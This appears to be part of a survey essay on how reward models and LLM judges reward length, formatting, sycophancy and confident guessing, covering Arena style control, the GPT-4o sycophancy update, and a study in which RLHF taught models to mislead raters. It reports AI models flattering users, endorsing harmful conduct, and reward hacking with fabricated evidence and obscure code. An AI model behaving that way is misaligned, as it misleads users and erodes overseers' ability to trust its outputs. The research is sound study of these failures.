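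The site, now called Arena, still uses style control when it ranks models. It tells voters that it uses Bradley-Terry partly because the method extends easily to extra variables, "which we use for style control".

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, announced the downloadable model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for a specially tuned variant, "an experimental chat version". That variant ranked second. With style control on, it ranked fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), and testers were reporting that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms.

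Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The published answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it was a chat-optimised version and that the company tests different versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Arena then tested the model that Meta had actually released, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd.

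Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so the four style variables explain little of the gap between second and 32nd. Voters may have liked features that those variables don't measure, or the experimental version may also have given better answers. The ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores.

Some evidence suggests that voters liked features the variables had missed. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as labelled by a Gemini model. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This analysis is observational too, so it can't show how much of Maverick's score came from cheerfulness and how much from substance.

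Arena has also changed its rules to require developers to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one they will publish. Under the policy, last updated in April 2026, Arena removes the score if the two differ. The rule prevents a repeat of the Maverick substitution, but a developer can still tune the public model to please voters.

### Where graders and readers disagree

A grader's preference for formatting is a fault only if it goes beyond what readers want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared graders' preferences with people's for five features: length, structure (chiefly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Graders compared the version with the feature to the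 version with it removed, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The paper's own authors judged the vagueness pairs, which answered questions about language-processing research.

The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges. On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Random guessing would conflict about 50% of the time, though some of the conflict reflects disagreement among people. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 21%. For vagueness, conflict with the human majority exceeded 50%. The LLM judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

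Structure was the exception. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, at about the same rate, and the two conflicted in only about 15% of cases or slightly fewer. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure belongs. Since graders of both kinds responded so strongly to these pairs, this is probably a copying error.)

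Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward model chose it | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for conflict |
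|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general benchmark, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The retraining probably overcorrected for structure. Every new example paired structure with the worse answer, which was misleading because readers usually liked it.

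### Judges from 2025, and what helped

The LLM judges that Soumik tested favored Markdown more than human readers did. Each judge compared 50 pairs of texts in both orders, with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time.

| Judge | Net preference for Markdown, all pairs | Markdown chosen, 30 pairs |
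|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |

For every judge except Llama, this score is much further from zero than its score on expanded answers. That includes GPT-4o and Claude, which showed almost no preference for length, so a judge that doesn't reward padding may still favour bullet points. Soumik ran the tests in mid-2025 and published them in 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

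Asking the judge to analyse the answers step by step before its verdict helped most consistently, though only partly. It lowered Gemini Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. Running each comparison in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differ changed the scores by at most 0.06. This is expected, because a judge biased towards Markdown will choose it in either position.

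A third method combined both orders with step-by-step analysis and a five-part rubric. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark, but Claude's preference for Markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. Better overall agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge has stopped overvaluing formatting. Soumik recommends stripping the formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it, but tested neither.

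Markdown is only one kind of presentation. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, used a language model to search for unknown biases by rewriting wrong answers and studying how judges explained their mistakes. They found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel-sounding information. Some of these may be noise, because their test accepted any candidate that raised the judge's error rate at all. Still, a fix that counts headings and asterisks will miss other biases.

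### Are formatted answers simply easier to use?

One defence of these graders is that lists and headings help people find what they need, and Soumik's results by topic partly support it. Gemini Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time on maths questions, where numbered steps are useful. In creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also chose structured answers about nine times in ten.

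Soumik's two readers liked Markdown much less than that. One of them was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so 57% is a rough estimate with a margin of about 13 points either way. Even the top of that range, 70%, is well below the rates for both Gemini models and Claude. The two groups of readers may have differed because they saw different questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues used short questions from Chatbot Arena, which often suit a list, while Soumik's questions included fiction and coding. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to make the answers "more structured", which may have improved their organisation as well as their formatting. Readers in both studies chose the answer they preferred, and neither study tested whether formatting helped anyone understand an answer or find a fact faster.

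Lists, headings and bold text do win points by themselves, and most of the LLM judges tested reward them more than readers do. Human voters on Arena give little credit for them once length is held fixed. The preference is partly justified and depends on the question, so training a grader to ignore or penalize all formatting would make it worse at predicting what readers want. A better target is for the grader to choose the formatted version as often as readers do for that kind of answer, which may be most of the time for a short factual question and hardly ever for a story.

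## Why do graders reward agreement and praise?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It changes what an answer claims, whereas length and formatting can change while the content stays the same. It is also harder to penalise, because users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them.

Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours: agreeing with a user's wrong claim, praising the user or the user's work, and endorsing something the user has done. A reply can show one of these without the others. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the policy replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user's claim but endorses their conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this kind of affirmation *social sycophancy*.

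Agreement with a wrong claim earns reward when the rater can't tell that the claim is wrong, or believes it too. Praise is pleasant and often contains no factual error for a rater to catch. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the flattering version of an answer much more often than people did. No answer key settles whether someone's conduct deserves endorsement, and in a chatbot the person pleased by the endorsement is often the one who rates the answer. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people who were on one side of a dispute, or imagined that they were, rated answers endorsing that side about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't.

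A test for one kind of sycophancy may miss another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

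### What raters chose in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first systematic evidence that graders contribute to sycophancy. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected to its answer. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%.

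The team then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and the team fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from these labels. The regression got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

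No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, which at beta = 0.1 changes the odds under the optimised policy elevenfold. This assumes that no other reward offsets the difference. When the user is wrong, the reward for truthfulness counts against agreement, and the outcome depends on which reward is stronger.

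Sharma and colleagues tested this directly by comparing answers that convincingly agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it, across 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeable answer to a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a similar reward model. The agreeable answers were therefore likely to be more detailed and persuasive whatever their stance. Lamparth and colleagues found that length and sycophancy also tend to be linked in language models' answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time.

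Crowd workers also mostly preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The beliefs being corrected weren't their own, and they had no internet access, so they most likely believed well-written falsehoods. Collecting more ratings of this kind would not solve this problem.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on agreement with users. In one test, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the policy was scored on how often it repeated the mistake. It did so less often with best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers, but more often after Claude 2's reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the covariance rule, because the direction of change depends on the prompts and the answers the policy already writes, as well as the grader.

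### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance rule to prompts in which the user is wrong. They divide the starting policy's answers to such a prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The difference between the two averages is the *mean reward gap*.

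If the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough, because one excellent correction can outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They choose it over nine of them 55% of the time, a log-odds of 0.2 each. The tenth correction is so convincing that they choose the agreeing answer only 5% of the time, a log-odds of −2.9. The average is about −0.1, so training would reduce agreement even though raters slightly preferred it in nine of the ten pairs.

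Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

One study measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored all of them with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. As predicted, best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

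Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, it picks the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. With beta as the price of drift, the penalty for a prompt is

λ = max{ 0, β · log( E[exp(r/β) | agrees] / E[exp(r/β) | corrects] ) }.

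Each expectation is an average over the starting model's answers of that type. λ is close to the mean reward gap when beta is large, and depends on the few highest-scoring answers in each group when beta is small. If every agreeing answer earns exactly 0.4 more than every correction, λ is 0.4 at any beta. If corrections already score higher by this measure, λ is zero and training is unchanged.

The correction has only a theoretical basis so far, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. To apply it, a developer must know that the user is wrong and have a detector that recognises agreement, whether stated or implied. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a policy that started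 out sycophantic would stay that way.

### Agreement that graders didn't cause

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested open models for sycophancy, including before any grader had scored them. They ran 13 saved versions, from the raw base model to the released one, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities.

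The push that a user's claim gives to the suggested answer can be separated from the lead that the model's own answer had beforehand. If both are measured in log-odds, the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can't overturn a lead of 3 (odds of about 20 to 1), but it can overturn a lead of 1. Preference training makes models more certain, so a trained model may change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Studies that count only changed answers can't distinguish greater certainty from less deference to the user, which may be one reason they have disagreed about where sycophancy begins.

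Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to give in when a user objected arose later. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, but every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base did at the same level of certainty. When the objection named an alternative, most trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as shaky ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsidering the evidence.

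Some of the later versions had only been trained to imitate example answers and had not yet learned from preference comparisons. A model can therefore start giving in without graders, unless the example answers came from models that graders had already shaped. Graders can strengthen the habit, and training with a grader that strongly disfavoured it should remove it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

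On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It followed on 2 May with a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company wrote that it trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they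 weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The covariance rule shows how that can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with agreement is the weighted sum of their covariances with agreement. Suppose the primary signal has a covariance of −0.05 with agreement and the thumbs signal has +0.10. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total is −0.02, and training makes the policy less agreeable. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% raises the total to +0.01, so training makes the policy more agreeable.

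Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. The episode fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because several things changed at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the new signal.

The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about tone and style. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, so OpenAI decided to release it. This trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured much the same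 approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. These changes address the failure directly. Its plan to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction is less promising. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so a measure based on whether users come back could reward sycophancy.

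### Reward models and the mistaken user

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for a bias toward agreement as well as length. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. Then they added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model scored an answer that agreed with it highest.

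| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa, the 2023 model, agreed with users at about the same rate whether they were right or wrong. AllenAI's model is recent and scores well on general benchmarks, but in more than half of cases a wrong suggestion made it demote an answer it had ranked first. A lack of knowledge can't explain these failures, because the reward models had already identified the right answers.

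The team then tried the remedy that had worked for length, this time removing the direction that separates answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from answers that disagree. On BIG-bench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, this lowered the rate at which Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured answers that agreed with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But among questions the reward model had first got wrong, the share it corrected after a correct suggestion from the user also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The result was worse for AllenAI's model on maths, where its rate of accepting correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28% and its rate of agreeing with wrong users rose from 76% to 89%.

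The direction represents whether an answer matches what the user suggested, whether or not the suggestion is true. Fein and colleagues checked this by training a classifier on the reward model's activations to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. It scored from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, well below similar classifiers for verbosity. Removing the direction therefore overcorrects, because it discards the user's correct information along with the mistakes. A better fix would have to depend on whether the user is right, as the penalty of Shapira and colleagues does, but in training a developer can be sure of that only on questions with known answers.

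### Endorsing what people did

Questions about a user's conduct rarely have known answers, and the best available substitute is the consensus of other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in the full version of their study, published in *Science* in March under the same title. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three kinds of prompt. They then counted how often the answers that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

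On general requests for advice, the models affirmed users at a rate 48 points above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing deception, illegal acts and other harmful conduct, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's headline is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That number appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points and a much larger difference in relative terms.

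Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured how endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the community had judged them to be at fault, then read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves more in the right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The effects were smaller, with endorsement making participants rate themselves 25% more in the right and leaving them 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

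One experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps separate the effects of endorsement from those of a friendly tone. They varied whether the answer sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether participants were told the answer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference either. Training a policy to sound less gushing would therefore leave the effects of endorsement in place if the policy still took the user's side.

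The experiments measured people's stated intentions, not their later behavior. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes avoided that problem and showed larger effects. In every experiment, participants preferred the sycophantic answers even though those answers made their judgment worse. This finding matters most for graders, because a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to endorse the user even if it imitated the raters perfectly.

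### Has factual agreement fallen while endorsement remains?

Agreement with users' factual errors has probably fallen in the better graders, but it is still common. Skywork's best model sided with a wrong user about 24% of the time, compared with 63% for the 2023 model. AllenAI's had barely improved, at 58%. These comparisons are rough because each reward model was tested only on questions it could answer. Every trained policy that Yao and colleagues examined still gave in to an unsupported objection more readily than its base model. Most of those policies were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

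Penalizing agreement is only one way developers can reduce a grader's preference for it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model score answers in a conversation that began with the user asking for the truth. Best-of-N selection using these scores consistently produced less sycophantic answers than selection using the model's ordinary scores.

There is no comparable sign of improvement in endorsement of conduct. The *Science* study describes models of GPT-4o's generation, and a newer model might do better on the same posts. It is therefore plausible but unproven that factual agreement has fallen while endorsement remains. Establishing this would require both kinds of test on successive versions of the same models. The incentives do favor this pattern. A developer can catch agreement with a false claim by checking the answer, and raters who know the truth will mark it down.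 But endorsement can please raters without any error in their ratings, so a developer who wants less of it has to train against what users say they prefer.

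## Do graders prefer confident answers to honestly uncertain ones?

A policy that isn't sure of an answer can state it flatly, decline to answer, or hedge with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". A hedge leaves the claim unchanged and warns the reader not to rely on it too much. Like agreement with the user, hedging is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a grader can't simply reward or punish it. Fein and colleagues set out how a grader that knows the right answer should score the possibilities:

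correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

The sizes of the gaps determine when a policy should hedge. Let g be the amount that directness adds to the score of a correct answer, and l the amount it takes off a wrong one. A policy that is right with probability p gains p·g − (1 − p)·l on average by dropping the hedge, so hedging pays only when

p < l / (g + l).

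If the gaps l and g are equal, the policy should hedge whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If l is three times g, it should hedge whenever its confidence is below 75%. But if the grader scores a wrong answer higher for being direct, l is negative, and the policy should never hedge, however unsure it is.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with explicit confidence scores. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and made two versions of each answer, one with an added line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 and one with a line stating 0 to 3. The reward model ArmoRM consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. So did a model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a grader.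 When the worse answer was labeled with high confidence and the better one with low confidence, both graders chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the added lines.

Preference-trained models showed a matching tendency to express high confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, before and after preference training. The ratings were spread out before training and mostly near the top afterwards.

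They tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low on the answer that raters chose, and low above high on the answer they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

r = r₀ + 2 (r₀ − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r₀ is the score of the answer with its confidence line removed, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if s is 1 and loses a point if s is 0. For an answer one point below average, the adjustments are reversed.

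Both remedies improved calibration (the match between stated confidence and accuracy) in two families of policy across six datasets, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. On grade-school maths, fine-tuning the reward model cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 points for a Llama policy and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. A control policy trained on the same prompts with the original reward model was less well calibrated, which is good evidence that the reward model was part of the cause of poor calibration.

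Both remedies rely on the raters' choice or an above-average score, not on whether an answer is correct. If a reward model overrates long answers, the adjustment will also teach the policy to be confident in long wrong ones.

### Reward models and hedged answers

People rarely end an answer with a number, so the test by Fein and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers from four sets of questions, then scored the answers with the same five reward models they had tested for length and sycophancy.

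The five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI's model, which chose the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of factual questions. On maths, the four newer models chose the hedged version less than 6% of the time.

The reward models picked the correct answer over a direct wrong one an average of 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model, which led the leaderboard at the time, chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The preference for directness also had little to do with whether the models could identify the correct answer. On maths questions they had got wrong, the four newer models scored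 the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time.

The projection that Fein and colleagues used against length bias worked well here. Removing the direction that separates hedged from direct answers brought the accuracy lost to hedging within 4 points of zero for every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, a reward model's preference depended on whether it had got the question right. It still preferred the direct version of the correct answer 56% to 77% of the time on questions it had got right, but preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations on those it had got wrong. The bias had apparently hidden some useful information about the model's uncertainty.

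Fein and colleagues separately tested calibration. They first recorded whether each reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated grader would favour higher confidence on the questions it gets right. The table gives the correlation between correctness and preferred confidence level for different strengths of projection, where 0 is the unmodified reward model.

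| Reward model | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full strength doubled the calibration of Skywork's larger Qwen model but cut that of the two Llama models by more than half. At strength 1.5, calibration collapsed in all four newer models. A strength of 1 removes the confidence signal completely, so 1.5 reverses it at half its original size. The grader then probably prefers low confidence as indiscriminately as it once preferred high, which would explain the collapse. Half strength was the only setting that didn't lower calibration in any model, so it is the safest starting point for a developer who can't test several settings.

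### Judges that mark down a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar test of five LLM judges. In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. In the other, it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common expressions of certainty or doubt to the answers, and people checked the edited versions. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. The first two columns cover only correct answers, all written by GPT-4.

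| Judge | Correct answer accepted, plain | Correct answer accepted, hedged | Right one of a pair chosen, both plain | Right one chosen, only it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the hedged correct answers even though it was given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge that accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged, but it also lost accuracy on pairs. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might reasonably read that as declining to answer. This could explain part of the drop on single answers, but it is less likely to explain the results on pairs, where an error meant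 preferring a wrong answer.

Most judges marked down emphatic phrases such as "very confidently" as well as hedges, though they marked down hedges more. These judges favoured plain statements without expressions of confidence or doubt.

Nine people did the first task on 100 questions. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, so human judges who are given the right answer seem to ignore hedging. The effect on model judges was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers were hedged. All five model judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so newer judges may do better.

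### Why guessing pays on benchmarks

A scoring rule can encourage false confidence even when the grader has no bias against hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models still state plausible falsehoods after training meant to stop them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average even at p = 0.01.

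The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, an answer earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. In general, a threshold t calls for a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right, and abstains on the rest. A second policy gives the same 60 answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 8 right. On accuracy alone, the second policy wins 62 to 54. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the first policy scores 54 − 18 = 36 and the second scores 62 − 114 = −52.

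Kalai and colleagues also want the benchmark to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot, so the appropriate penalty varies. If the penalty isn't stated, a policy has to use one level of caution throughout, and a benchmark with a different threshold will rank it lower. Stating the penalty lets one policy do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

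Better models won't remove the problem, because some questions have no answer that any model could find, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Scoring by accuracy can also give developers a reason to leave out a fix that reduces errors. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the argument published in *Nature*, the team had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced the number of correct answers.

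Most established benchmarks have not changed since 2025. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed that year, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge with a 10-point scale, on which an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with invented details. The *Nature* version of their paper, from April 2026, again found that most popular benchmarks reward guessing. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reported that four older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, also reward guessing, and noted that developers use GSM8K for training rewards too. In that training, GRPO gives an admission of ignorance the same reward as a wrong number.

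Some newer evaluations do penalize wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering improves a system's expected score only when it is more than 80% confident. The systems aren't told about the penalty, because the goal is to measure how often they abstain in the form customers buy them. This is sensible for comparing products, since customers don't announce penalties either, but it doesn't test whether a system can follow a stated rule.

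### Errors that people find convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what preference training does when human raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. One 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another of the same size wrote programs. The team trained the first against one of two reward models and the second on whether its programs passed two simple tests. Then 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. All of them earned more for correct verdicts.

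Training raised people's approval of the policies' output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed its accuracy. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the rate of false approvals rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, from 47% to 70% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained policies invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

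In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the story task. The training program cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the training with the Arena-based reward model and a newer policy, and gave both models the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

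They also reran it with the new policy but the old, missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition reward hacking had disappeared. The usual definition also covers cases where the reward rises while quality stays flat, so this run would probably still count as reward hacking.

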